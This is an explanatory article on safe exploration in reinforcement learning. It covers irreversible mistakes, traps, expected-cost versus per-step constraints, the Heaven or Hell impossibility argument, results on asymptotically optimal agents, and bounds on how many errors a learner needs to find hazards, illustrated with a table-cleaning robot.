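# Learning from irreversible mistakes, and how much damage a learner must be allowed

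## What makes a mistake irreversible, and why do most learning methods assume it is not?

Safe exploration is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn by trying unfamiliar actions while keeping the harm within a stated limit. This is difficult because agents usually learn by trial and error, which works well as long as the agent can recover from its errors. An error that destroys the agent, or something the agent cannot restore, may leave it unable to try again.

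Most of the theory belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behavior to score higher. For example, a cleaning robot might work on a table divided into a row of ten squares, with the floor past the tenth. The robot's *state* is the square it stands on. At each time step it picks an *action*: move left, move right, or stay and wipe. Wiping earns a *reward* of 0.8 points on squares one to nine and 1 point on square ten, where the crumbs collect. The edge is slippery, so each wipe on square ten carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of falling to the floor, where the robot earns nothing.

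A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, such as "go to square ten and wipe". A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, consists of the states, the actions, the average rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

At the start the robot knows neither the rewards nor the probabilities, so it has to *explore*, which means taking actions that do not currently look best to find out what they do. One common rule, epsilon-greedy, picks a random action some of the time. Another, R-max, values every insufficiently tried action as if it gave the maximum reward. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that such rules make no attempt to avoid danger. On the table R-max is the worse of the two. The robot has not yet tried moving right from square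 ten, so R-max assigns that move the maximum value and the robot drives off the edge.

A learner's *regret* is the reward it loses compared with a reference policy, usually the best one. Tuynman and Ortner (2022), in *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents*, write regret over $T$ steps as $R_T = T\rho^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$, where $\rho^*$ is the best achievable average reward per step and $r_t$ is the reward the agent received at step $t$. A good algorithm keeps regret growing more slowly than $T$, so the average loss per step shrinks toward zero.

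### Irreversible for whom, by when, at what price

An irreversible mistake is an action whose harm the learner cannot make up for with any later action. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give the example of a car crash, which excellent driving afterward cannot make up for. They call such errors catastrophes, meaning that they ruin the entire attempt. A catastrophe in this sense can be small, such as a fall by a cleaning robot that cannot get back up. Lying on the floor is then a *trap*, a state with poor prospects that the learner cannot leave.

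Whether a mistake can be reversed is a separate question from how much harm it does. If the robot knocks over a jug and floods the table, the harm is severe, but the robot can mop up the water. If it wipes away a phone number that someone had penciled on the table, the harm may be tiny, but the robot cannot recover the number. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of software agents into five classes, from "no effect" to "irreversible". It keeps this scale separate from severity because an action that can be compensated for may still do serious damage before that happens.

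Irreversibility also depends on more than the action itself. The robot without arms cannot undo its fall, but an owner in the same room can do so in five seconds. For software, Waghmare and Sufi count an action as exactly restorable only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent already has the authority to write that state back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. Deleting a public message does not meet the third condition if people have already read it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that an agent built on a language model can always discard its own memory of what it did, but this does not undo the action's effects on the outside world.

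An edit that was fully reversible can also become only partly reversible once someone else has changed the same file. Waghmare and Sufi simulated an agent's edit to a text file, let a second writer change another paragraph, and then restored the saved copy. In all four versions of the file, this erased the second writer's work. Merging the changes paragraph by paragraph preserved that work, but when both edits touched the same line, the merge procedure stopped without resolving the conflict.

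The remaining factor is the cost of undoing an action. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, call an action reversible within a budget $k$ if the agent can return to its previous state at a cost of at most $k$. Their example is a shopping agent that places an order and then wants its full cart back. Before shipping, it must cancel the order, search for the item again and add it to the cart, which costs 3 units in total. After shipping, it must return the item instead of cancelling, which costs 10 units and brings the total to 12. These are best-case costs. The item may sell out each time the agent tries to add it, so the worst-case cost has no upper limit, even though the agent will eventually succeed. *Revisable by Design* classifies an action as "irreversible" if undoing it is possible but prohibitively expensive. This seems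 sensible, but somebody has to decide what counts as prohibitive.

### Three assumptions that make trial and error safe

Plaut and colleagues observe that nearly all of learning theory assumes the learner can recover from any error. This assumption takes several forms, and the table violates each one.

Many algorithms rely on *resets*, which return the agent to the start after each episode of learning. If a simulated robot falls off a table, it loses only the rest of that episode. If a real robot falls, a person has to pick it up, and a lamp it broke on the way down stays broken. A survey of robotics by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, lists the human effort of resets among the drawbacks of real attempts, and adds that a failure may damage an object or strand the robot where it cannot continue its plan. Plaut and colleagues argue that even if designers train a sufficiently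 general agent in a laboratory, where resets are easy, it will still meet new situations after it leaves, when nobody is there to reset its environment.

Where there are no resets, theorists usually assume that the MDP is *communicating*, meaning that from any state, some policy leads to any other. In *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) measured how well connected an MDP is by its *diameter* $D$, the average number of steps the quickest route takes between the two states that are farthest apart. If the table had a wall around it, $D$ would be 9. Their algorithm has a regret of at most about $DS\sqrt{AT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, for $S$ states and $A$ actions. They also proved a lower bound of order $\sqrt{DSAT}$ for every algorithm, so a slow way back reduces reward whatever the method. Without the wall, no policy leads from the floor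 to the table, so $D$ is infinite and the upper bound guarantees nothing. Tuynman and Ortner explicitly state the assumption that the agent can always recover from a single wrong action. Much of the field still relies on it, as in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025).

Some authors write "ergodic" for what others call communicating. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the textbook definition of an ergodic MDP, which is stricter. Under every fixed deterministic policy, the agent must end up circulating in the same set of states wherever it starts. Even the walled table fails this test, since a robot with the policy "always wipe" stays forever on the square where it started.

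Theorists also assume a *bounded loss*. They scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, because a learner could otherwise miss one enormous reward and never know. In the simplest setting, online prediction, the agent answers a series of questions and its answers don't affect later questions, so a wrong answer loses at most one point. When actions do affect later steps, as with a robot on a table, capping each step's reward does not limit the loss from an action to one point. A robot that falls off the table at step 10 of a million-step run can lose up to one point on each of the remaining 999,990 steps. A scale from 0 to 1 also seems inadequate for some harms, such as the robot falling on a child.

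Comparing the agent with the best policy from its current state also assumes recovery, though less obviously. Plaut and colleagues object that this comparison completely ignores the lasting harm of the fall. Once the robot is on the floor, no action earns any reward, so whatever it does from then on counts as optimal.

A learner can also have a small average loss and still be almost certain to suffer a catastrophe. Suppose the robot wipes only square ten, where each wipe carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of a fall. Its chance of still being on the table after 10,000 wipes is about 1 in 22,000. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore multiply the chances of surviving each step instead of adding up scores, and require the agent's total shortfall against a mentor, not just its average shortfall, to go to zero.

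The standard assumptions serve a purpose. Without any assumption, an untried action might lead to lasting high or low reward with no way to tell which (the "Heaven or Hell" problem), and no algorithm can have a performance guarantee. The question is which assumption should replace recoverability.

### How safe exploration became a subject

Researchers worried about rare, large losses well before they worried about exploration itself. In 1994 Matthias Heger proposed judging a policy by its worst possible outcome instead of its average. In later tests, the resulting algorithm was so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good. Other methods estimated the probability of ending in an error state, but they had to visit error states repeatedly to do so. Learning to avoid helicopter crashes this way would require repeated crashes.

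In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) criticized the recoverability assumption, or ergodicity in the loose sense, which they described informally as "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". A robot helicopter, for example, cannot recover from a crash. They complained that other researchers presented the assumption as a harmless technicality, when most physical systems would break before the exploration was finished.

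Under their replacement, a policy is safe at level $\delta$ if an agent recalled at a random moment can return to its home state with probability at least $\delta$. They did not require certainty, since an unlucky sequence of events can break almost any machine. Even so, deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general. They therefore computed a stricter condition, which made exploration slower, and tested the method on simulated Martian terrain, among other problems.

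Two of that paper's points still hold. Safety is a property of policies rather than individual states, since wiping square ten once carries a small risk of a fall, but wiping it a thousand times carries a 63% chance. The agent also needs beliefs that link one state to another, so that it can learn something about a state before going there. A weakness is that "home" covers only what the state description includes. If the description leaves out a vase, a robot that smashes the vase and drives home still counts as having explored safely.

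García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, organized the scattered work in the field. They defined safe reinforcement learning as learning to maximize expected return where reasonable performance or respect for safety constraints matters "during the learning and/or deployment processes". They divided the methods into those that change what the agent optimizes and those that change how it explores, for example by using a teacher's demonstrations or advice. An agent that explores at random, they pointed out, has to enter a bad state before it can label the state as bad. They concluded that in a high-risk environment, an agent cannot avoid all such states without outside knowledge.

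A year later *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed safe exploration among five research problems for the wider field. Its example was an office-cleaning robot that should experiment with mopping strategies without trying a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Amodei and colleagues accepted that engineers can hard-code a few rules, such as making a helicopter climb whenever it gets too low. They doubted that this would work for an agent running a power grid, where nobody can list the possible failures in advance. Most examples at the time were machines that move, but by 2026 Waghmare and Sufi were considering the same problem for programs that edit files, databases and access rights.

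### An average limit and a ban

A designer who wants to rule out harm has to write the rule down, and the usual framework for it is the *constrained MDP*. It adds to the reward a separate *cost*, for instance 1 for each fall and 0 otherwise, together with a condition on that cost. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven versions of the condition. Two of them mark the main divide. One limits the expected total cost of a run,

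$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_h c(s_h,a_h)\Big] \le \xi,$$

where $c$ is the cost of taking action $a_h$ in state $s_h$ at step $h$ (leaving out a discount on later costs) and $\xi$ is the limit. The other requires $\Pr[c(s_h,a_h) \le \xi] = 1$ at every single step, so that with $\xi = 0$ no cost may occur at all.

The expected-cost version is among the most popular because expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so an algorithm can combine the two into one weighted sum and otherwise work as before. But an expectation is an average over many runs, so it cannot distinguish steady small harm from a rare disaster. If the limit is an average of one broken cup per day, a robot that breaks one cup every day complies, and so does a robot that breaks nothing on 99 days out of 100 and pulls down a shelf of 100 cups on the other.

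A tight limit does not remove the problem. If the table robot is allowed an average of 0.01 falls per day, ten wipes a day on square ten satisfy the limit, because together they carry a risk of just under 1%. Among a thousand such robots, about ten would fall on the first day. A single robot that keeps this up for a year has a 97% chance of falling, even though it stays within the limit every day.

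Baumann and colleagues find the same gap between the average and a single run in reward. Their delivery robot earns 90 points per trip on a direct route, with a 1% risk of destruction each time, or 80 points on a safe detour. The direct route has the higher expected reward per trip, about 89 points to 80. But a robot that always takes it completes an average of 99 deliveries before it is destroyed, earning about 8,900 points in total. A robot that always takes the detour passes that total after 112 trips.

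A designer can also use an expected-cost limit to cap the chance of any fall in a run. The probability of at least one fall is never greater than the expected number of falls, so a limit well below one keeps that probability low too. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this fact. For a run of 1,000 steps and a tolerated risk of 1%, each safe step subtracts 0.00001 from a total, each unsafe step adds almost 1, and the expected total must not rise above zero. Without discounting, the chance that a run contains an unsafe step is then at most 1%. The condition is stricter than it needs to be, and the 1% applies to each run, so the risk still builds up over a long working life, as it does under the daily limit.

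In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021), "zero violation" means that, with high probability, the agent never exceeds its *expected*-cost limit while it learns. If the limit allows 0.01 falls per episode, an agent with zero violations may still fall. Even this weaker guarantee requires the agent to start with a policy already known to be strictly safe. An agent that knows only that such a policy exists has to accept some violations while it searches for one.

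## Can any agent learn a new hazard without meeting it?

A *hazard* is a situation and an action that together can cause serious harm, such as standing on the last square of a table and moving right. It is *novel* for a learner that has no experience of it or of anything like it. A learner that gets all its information from its own trials cannot recognize a novel hazard before meeting it. A short proof shows this for every learning algorithm, with any amount of computing power.

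### Two chutes

Suppose the cleaning robot has to leave its table by one of two covered chutes, left or right. One chute ends on a huge walled table where the robot earns 1 point per step forever. The other ends on the floor, where it earns nothing and cannot leave. Marcus Hutter published this puzzle in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, calling the outcomes heaven and hell. Later authors call it the Heaven or Hell problem.

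Call it Left World if the left chute leads to the good table, and Right World if the right chute does.

1. Until the robot chooses, it observes exactly the same things in both worlds.
2. A learning algorithm can base its choice only on what it has observed, plus perhaps a random number. It therefore takes the left chute with the same probability $q$ in both worlds.
3. Over the next $T$ steps, compared with a robot that knows the way, it loses an average of $(1-q)T$ points in Left World and $qT$ points in Right World.
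4. These two losses add up to $T$ whatever $q$ is, so in at least one world the robot loses $T/2$ or more.

Its regret grows in proportion to $T$, so the average loss per step never shrinks. The robot learns everything about the chutes from a single slide, but it can't use that knowledge once it is on the floor.

General knowledge of the problem doesn't help. Osband and Van Roy (2016) point out in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* that the agent may know the entire structure, including what lies at the end of the chutes. If each chute is equally likely to be the good one, no algorithm has expected regret below $T/2$. Caution doesn't help either, because a robot that judges each chute by its worst possible outcome scores both at zero and still has to pick one.

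The regret comes from the comparison with a robot that knows where each chute leads. If a coin toss after the choice decided where each chute led, no policy could beat any other, so every policy would have zero regret. Half of the robots would still end up on the floor, so a policy can have low regret without being safe, even when the comparison is fair.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a version without a heaven. The agent has two actions, $a$ and $b$. In one environment, $a$ earns 1 point and changes nothing, while $b$ moves the agent to a trap where it earns 0 for ever. The other environment is the same with $a$ and $b$ swapped. Every algorithm has regret proportional to the running time in at least one of the two. This is closer to an ordinary hazard, since the good outcome is only that nothing goes wrong. Kosoy also considers algorithms that guarantee low regret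 in sufficiently general environments, when regret doesn't count losses from past falls into traps. These algorithms, Kosoy says, eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they include a phase of random exploration.

A learner can also miss a hazard because it summarizes its data too much. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) considers planners that predict the results of their actions but use only the average prediction. In its example, a short crossing and a longer detour both lead to the goal. In one environment the crossing always works, and in the other it sometimes ends in a state with no exit. The average prediction is the same in both, even though the data may well include failed crossings, so the planner crosses equally often in both and loses time in at least one.

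### Why an agent that must become optimal everywhere destroys itself

The robot at the chutes has to choose immediately. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that even the modest goal of eventually performing well is dangerous for an agent with unlimited time.

They study agents that are *asymptotically optimal* in every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate to any desired accuracy. For each such environment $\nu$, the agent's policy $\pi$ must satisfy

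$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\right] = 0$$

with probability 1. Here $h_{<t}$ is everything that has happened before step $t$, and $V^\pi_\nu$ is the reward the agent can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. $V^*_\nu$ is the same quantity for the best policy.

Both values start from the agent's actual history, so once the robot is on the floor, the gap between them is zero. As Cohen and colleagues put it, "an agent in a trap is (finally) acting optimally". Hutter had already defended a measure of this kind in 2000. It counts the wrong chute as one wrong decision instead of $T$ lost points, which he thought fairer to an agent that had too little information to decide correctly. That seems a fair way to judge the agent's reasoning, but it leaves out the owner's continuing loss while the robot is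 on the floor.

The definition ignores past errors, so it is a much weaker requirement than low regret measured from the start. The theorem shows that it is still too strong. If an agent meets the definition in an environment that satisfies a condition called *No Heaven*, then with probability 1 any given event, including the agent's own destruction, will either happen or become *inaccessible*.

The No Heaven condition requires that the value of the agent's future never come arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1. The agent may receive the top reward infinitely often, but not on nearly every step forever. The table meets this condition because the safe squares give a reward of only 0.8 per step, and square ten gives 1 only until the robot falls.

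The main step of the proof is a lemma that the agent must "try everything" infinitely often. Suppose the robot wipes square ten 100 times, survives, and then stays on the safe squares for good. Now consider a second environment, identical to the real one until the 101st wipe of square ten, after which every step earns 1 point for ever. This environment is unrealistic, but it is computable, so the agent must become optimal there too. The robot's observations are the same in both environments until that wipe, so it stays on the safe squares in both. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, staying on the safe squares is worth 0.8, but in the second environment a trip to square ten would be worth more than 0.9 from anywhere on the table. This gap never closes, so the agent never becomes optimal in the second environment, which contradicts the definition.

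So the robot has to go back for the 101st wipe. The same argument applies to the 102nd and to every wipe after it. Each wipe carries a 1-in-1,000 risk of a fall, so the robot's chance of still being on the table drops below 1% after about 4,600 wipes and keeps falling toward zero. In the general proof, likewise, if a course of action causes destruction with probability at least $\varepsilon$ each time, the chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$.

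The condition matters because an agent already in heaven has nothing to gain from another experiment. Designers could in principle use this by guaranteeing near-maximal rewards forever and building an agent that recognizes the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues note that this would effectively freeze the agent's policy. It also wouldn't help the asymptotically optimal agents already described in theory, which try everything whether or not a heaven is available. One of them, based on Thompson sampling, repeatedly picks a possible world at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that world were real. As long as it gives some weight to the possibility that the floor is heaven, it will eventually drive there.

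The other possibility in the theorem is that destruction becomes inaccessible, meaning that from some time on, the agent no longer gets recurring, recognizable opportunities to bring about the event with at least some fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world nearly always has the means to destroy itself. They mention mental hospitals, where staff know that even a pen gives a patient this capacity. But inaccessibility can also be harmless. If the owner puts a wall around the table, the robot can no longer fall and can still do all its wiping. The theorem is a problem only where destruction remains repeatedly possible, or where removing the danger also removes most of what the agent can do.

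A weaker definition requires only that the *average* gap over time shrink to zero. An agent that meets it can experiment more and more rarely, but it is still not safe, because every event either happens or stops being regularly accessible.

An agent can avoid this fate by giving up the guarantee. AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, weighs all computable environments by their simplicity and maximizes its expected reward, and it may eventually stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified agent. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives nothing until an unknown step and 1 per step from then on, and the agent initially assigns a 50% probability to those rewards never starting. Trying action 1 at the first step has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent instead first tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99%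 sure that the rewards will never start. Another attempt would then be worth less than 0.46, so it stops trying. If the rewards were going to start at step 200, the agent will never find out.

Cohen and colleagues consider this behavior reasonable, and it is hard to disagree. But such an agent's safety depends entirely on its initial beliefs. If those were different, the same calculation could send it off the table at the first step.

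### Three objections

Real agents need not be optimal in every environment. A robot, for example, need not be ready for a world in which the 101st wipe brings an enormous reward. Once designers drop the requirement, the theorem no longer applies. But excluding an environment means assuming that it is not the real one, and an agent that has only its own trials cannot justify that assumption until it has run the experiment.

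In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter called a policy self-optimizing for a class of environments if its average reward converges to the best possible in each of them. He proved that if any policy is self-optimizing for a class, then so is a Bayesian agent that spreads its beliefs over the class. What an agent can achieve therefore depends mostly on which environments the designer includes, and much less on how ingenious the algorithm is. His later *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* lists classes for which self-optimizing policies exist, including prediction problems, repeated games and ergodic MDPs. The pair of worlds with the two chutes is not among them. Removing Right World would solve that problem, but someone would have to know that the left chute is the good one.

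Designers can also lower the target. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) covers environments where an agent may be unable to recover from initial wrong actions. For some classes of these environments, there is a policy whose long-run average reward at least matches a worst-case optimal value, roughly what an agent can still obtain after the worst start. This value is zero at the chutes, so the guarantee holds there, but even a robot on the floor meets it.

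Real hazards often resemble known ones. A robot that has fallen from a low shelf without damage has good reason to avoid the edge of a high one. Plaut and colleagues mention people who become careful with food after a serious but survivable case of food poisoning, though their own mathematical model doesn't capture this way of learning. The theorem doesn't account for such clues because it allows for environments in which past experience doesn't help predict the outcome of the next attempt.

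However, the learner can't find out from its own trials which resemblances matter. Plaut and colleagues discuss spots on an X-ray that measure 3 mm and 3.1 mm. These will usually carry about the same risk of cancer, but if the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, their similar size doesn't mean similar risk. A learner that has seen only smaller spots can't tell whether there is a jump, so it has to start with a notion of similarity that is right about cases it has not seen.

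A system that has passed its tests has probably also dealt with the hazards that resemble its training, so those that remain are disproportionately unfamiliar. Benjamin Plaut's *generalization and caution agenda* argues that designers would hopefully not have deployed a system that behaved badly in training, so if it behaves badly afterward, the likely cause is some difference between training and deployment. Plaut allows for exceptions, such as failures too rare for anyone to have noticed.

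People learn to avoid cliffs without falling off them by using information from sources other than their own trials at cliffs. By the time a child stands at the top of a cliff, it has fallen off chairs, adults have pulled it back from edges, and it has heard what happened to someone else. It may also have inherited some wariness from ancestors who survived. The falls from chairs are the closest to direct experience of cliffs, but they help only if the child assumes that a longer fall is worse.

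Cohen and colleagues mention that one of them, as a child, played with the idea that he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he could never find out and might be missing out on something enormous. He stayed uncertain because he didn't jump, just as a Bayesian agent stays uncertain when it stops exploring. He lost little by not testing the idea, since other people's falls had already shown what would happen.

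Human caution is therefore a good model for how to get around the impossibility, but it is not evidence against it. Kosoy argues that for any task a person can accomplish, the necessary prior knowledge already exists and only needs to be transferred to the algorithm. This is encouraging for tasks such as surgery or flying, but less so for hazards that no person has met or understood.

### What can tell the two worlds apart

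Plaut and colleagues sort approaches to this problem into three groups, which assume that the agent can recover from every error, give it prior knowledge, or give it outside help. The recoverability assumption rules out the floor on damage. The approaches that keep the floor draw on six sources, each of which relies on an assumption that the learner cannot safely check by itself.

- Prior knowledge can rule out Left World or Right World before the robot moves. Some research assumes that the agent knows exactly which actions cause a catastrophe, and some that it starts with one fully safe policy. Either way, the assumption is that the knowledge is correct and covers the hazard in question.

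- Similarity between situations lets the robot apply what it knows about one chute to another that looks like it. The added assumption is that similar situations carry similar risks. Plaut and colleagues call this *local generalization* and write it as $|\mu(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu(s,\pi^m(s'))| \le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$. Here $\mu(s,a)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\pi^m(s)$ is what a mentor would do there. In words, if the agent borrows the mentor's action from another situation $s'$, the change in safety is at most a constant $L$ times the distance between the two. Similarity also needs a starting point, since the agent must have learned about $s'$ somehow.

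- A safe fallback action, such as staying put, spares the robot the choice. This assumes that a harmless action exists in every situation and that the agent knows which one it is. A helicopter in mid-air cannot simply stop. The fallback may also be expensive. If staying put pays 0.8 points per step, a robot that never enters a chute is safe for ever, but it loses 0.2 points per step compared with a robot that knows the way, so its regret still grows in proportion to time. An option to abstain works on the same principle.

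- A mentor can point to the right chute. The assumption is that the mentor acts safely and answers before the robot acts. Kosoy requires an adviser who never enters a trap and who picks the best action with at least some small probability. Cohen and colleagues have a mentor do all the exploring for their own agent, Mentee. They prefer this to a mentor who only vetoes dangerous actions, because in a complex environment people may stay away from a dangerous sequence of actions merely because it is unfamiliar, without being able to recognize the danger when an agent proposes it.

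- The failures of others show where a chute leads if another robot has already gone down it. This assumes that the hazard affects both robots in the same way, and that news of the failure reaches the second robot in time. Somebody still has to meet the hazard first, so for the group as a whole the first error remains.

- Simulation lets the robot slide down a copy of the chute and start again. The assumption is that the copy leads where the real chute leads. Whoever builds the simulator must either know this or have captured enough of the underlying physics for the answer to emerge without anyone putting it in. Kosoy doubts that this is always possible, because a simulation does not reflect all the intricacies of the physical world.

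## How many errors does a learner need in order to find every hazard?

A learner without outside help cannot discover a novel hazard before encountering it, so it has to make some errors. The number depends mostly on whether the learner can infer anything about other hazards from the ones it has found. If it can't, it needs one error per hazard, and a very simple rule ensures that it makes no more than that.

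### One error per hazard

The rule comes from *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021). The learner repeatedly chooses among $K$ actions, of which $M$ are unsafe. An unsafe action $a$ causes damage with probability $\mu_a$ each time it is chosen, and the other actions never cause any. The learner survives the damage and always notices it. It drops an action for good the first time that action causes damage, and keeps trying the rest.

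Each unsafe action therefore causes one damaging event (a *first error*) and never a *repeat error*. The learner also never drops a safe action by mistake.

Castellano and colleagues also count *exposure*, the number of times the learner takes an unsafe action, whether or not harm follows that time. The average number of tries until action $a$ causes damage is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} n\,\mu_a(1-\mu_a)^{n-1} = \frac{1}{\mu_a},$$

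so the expected exposure is at most the sum of $1/\mu_a$ over the unsafe actions, however long the learner runs. Regret in problems of this kind usually grows without limit, because the learner can never be quite sure which action is best. Exposure stops growing because a single damaging event proves that an action is unsafe.

Suppose there are 10 actions and 3 are unsafe, with damage probabilities of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The learner suffers 3 damaging events, and its expected exposure is at most 1 + 10 + 100 = 111. The rarest hazard accounts for 100 of the 111 but causes only one damaging event, the same as each of the others. If the learner noticed only half of the damaging events, it would need two per hazard on average.

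Finding all the hazards takes much longer than 111 trials, because the learner spends most of its time on safe actions that it cannot yet tell apart from the rare hazard. If it picks at random among the remaining actions, and every unsafe action has a damage probability of at least $\mu_{\text{low}}$, the expected time until it drops the last one is at most

$$\frac{1}{\mu_{\text{low}}}\sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\frac{K-i}{M-i}.$$

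In the example, this bound is 100 × (10/3 + 9/2 + 8) ≈ 1,583 trials. The true average is about 817, lower than the bound because the bound treats all three hazards as equally rare, at the rate of the rarest.

However, the learner can't tell when it has found every hazard. An action with a 1% probability of causing damage has about a 5% chance of causing none in 300 trials. If the learner doesn't know how rare a hazard can be, no number of trials without damage proves that an action is safe.

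### When some damage is acceptable

Few real actions are perfectly safe, so a designer may accept any action whose damage probability is at most some limit $\mu$. One damaging event then no longer proves that an action is unsafe, so the learner has to let the action cause damage repeatedly before judging it.

Castellano and colleagues use a running score for each action. Damage adds $\log\frac{\mu}{\mu-\varepsilon}$ to the score, a clean trial subtracts $\log\frac{1-\mu+\varepsilon}{1-\mu}$, and the learner drops the action once the score reaches $\log(1/\alpha)$. Here $\varepsilon$ is a margin below the limit $\mu$, and $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable chance of wrongly dropping an action whose damage probability is at most $\mu-\varepsilon$.

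With a limit of 10%, a margin of 5 percentage points and $\alpha$ = 5%, each damaging trial adds 0.69 to a running total, each clean trial subtracts 0.05, and the learner drops the action when the total reaches 3.0. An action only just over the limit lasts roughly 150 trials and causes about 15 damaging events, compared with one under the strict rule. Actions with damage probabilities between 5% and 10% are acceptable, but the learner may still drop them, and there is no guarantee on how often this happens.

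One simulation used 1,000 actions, with damage probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 20% and a limit of 10%. A higher $\alpha$ reduced exposure but made the learner discard more safe actions. A designer can therefore choose $\alpha$ based on how many safe actions they are willing to lose to reduce damage.

### Delayed damage and damage budgets

An action can also be unsafe because of where it leads. Suppose square ten of the cleaning robot's table is so slippery that all three actions there can end in a fall. Moving right from square nine is then unsafe too, even though the robot cannot fall during that move.

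In the version for Markov decision processes, the learner marks an action in a state as unsafe if it causes damage or leads to a state where every action is already marked. The robot has to fall once for each of the three actions on square ten. The next time it moves there from square nine, it marks that move without falling again. The expected number of trials is at most of order $(L+1)\frac{|S||A|}{\rho}\log(|S||A|+1)$, for $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, where $\rho$ is the smallest nonzero transition probability and $L$ is the longest delay before damage can show. The proof assumes the learner can try any action in any state at any time, so somebody has to put the robot back on the table after every fall.

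Castellano and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot crossing a square room with an obstacle in the middle. They divided its positions, headings and steering choices into 28,224 combinations, and the robot spent two million episodes finding out which ones could lead to a collision. A learner given these results reached its goal in all 100 test runs. A standard learner without them reached it in 49 of 100 after 50,000 episodes. The comparison doesn't count the collisions the robot had during the two million episodes.

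A designer may also set a *damage budget*, the number of harmful events a learner may cause before it has failed. In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), Castellano, Min and colleagues require total damage in a run to stay within a budget $\Delta$ with probability 1. The agent must therefore remember how much of the budget remains. In their example, going left earns 1 point and causes 1 unit of damage, and going right ends the run. With a budget of 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right. A policy without memory can stay within the budget only by going right immediately, because if it had any chance of going left, it could do so six times.

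A limit of 5 on *average* damage would be weaker, because an agent without memory could average exactly 5 units and still exceed 5 in about a third of its runs.

To stay within its budget, the agent needs to know the smallest budget with which each action is still safe:

$$k_*(s,a) = \max_{s'}\Big[\mathbf{1}_d(s,a,s') + \min_{a'} k_*(s',a')\Big].$$

The maximum is over every state $s'$ that could follow, and $\mathbf{1}_d$ is 1 if damage is possible on the way there and 0 otherwise. The agent may take an action only if its remaining budget is at least $k_*$. To calculate $k_*$, the agent needs to know which outcomes are possible, but not how likely they are, so $k_*$ is much easier to learn than the best policy.

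The method exceeds the budget while it is learning. It samples every action in every state at least $\frac{1}{\mu}\log\frac{2|S|^2|A|}{\delta}$ times, where $\mu$ is now the smallest nonzero probability of any outcome and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of missing one. For the original table, with a 1-in-1,000 risk of falling and $\delta$ = 5%, this comes to about 9,600 samples of each action in each state, including about 9,600 drives off the edge. The guarantee covers only the finished policy, so the samples have to be collected where a fall does no harm.

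### What a shared rule saves

These learners treat every hazard as unrelated to the rest. When the simulated robot hits the wall at one point, it learns nothing about the same wall a little farther along. A learner that knows what kind of rule connects the hazards can find them all with far fewer errors.

Suppose the learner has a list $H$ of possible rules, one of which is correct. In each round it sees a case, predicts "safe" or "dangerous", and then finds out the answer. The *halving algorithm* predicts whatever most of the remaining rules predict, then deletes the rules that were wrong. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining rules, so the learner makes at most $\log_2|H|$ mistakes.

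Ten unrelated actions can be safe or unsafe in $2^{10}$ = 1,024 combinations, so the halving algorithm may make ten mistakes, one per action as before. But if the learner knows that one of eight rules decides which actions are dangerous, it makes at most three mistakes, however many actions there are.

The logarithm is only an upper limit. In 1987 Nick Littlestone found the exact number of mistakes that the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case, now called the *Littlestone dimension*. It is the largest number of questions an opponent can ask, choosing each one based on the earlier answers, such that every possible sequence of answers fits some rule on the list. Suppose exactly one of a million mushroom species is poisonous. There are then a million possible rules, and the halving bound is 19 mistakes. The Littlestone dimension is only 1, because a learner can call every species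 edible until its first mistake identifies the poisonous one.

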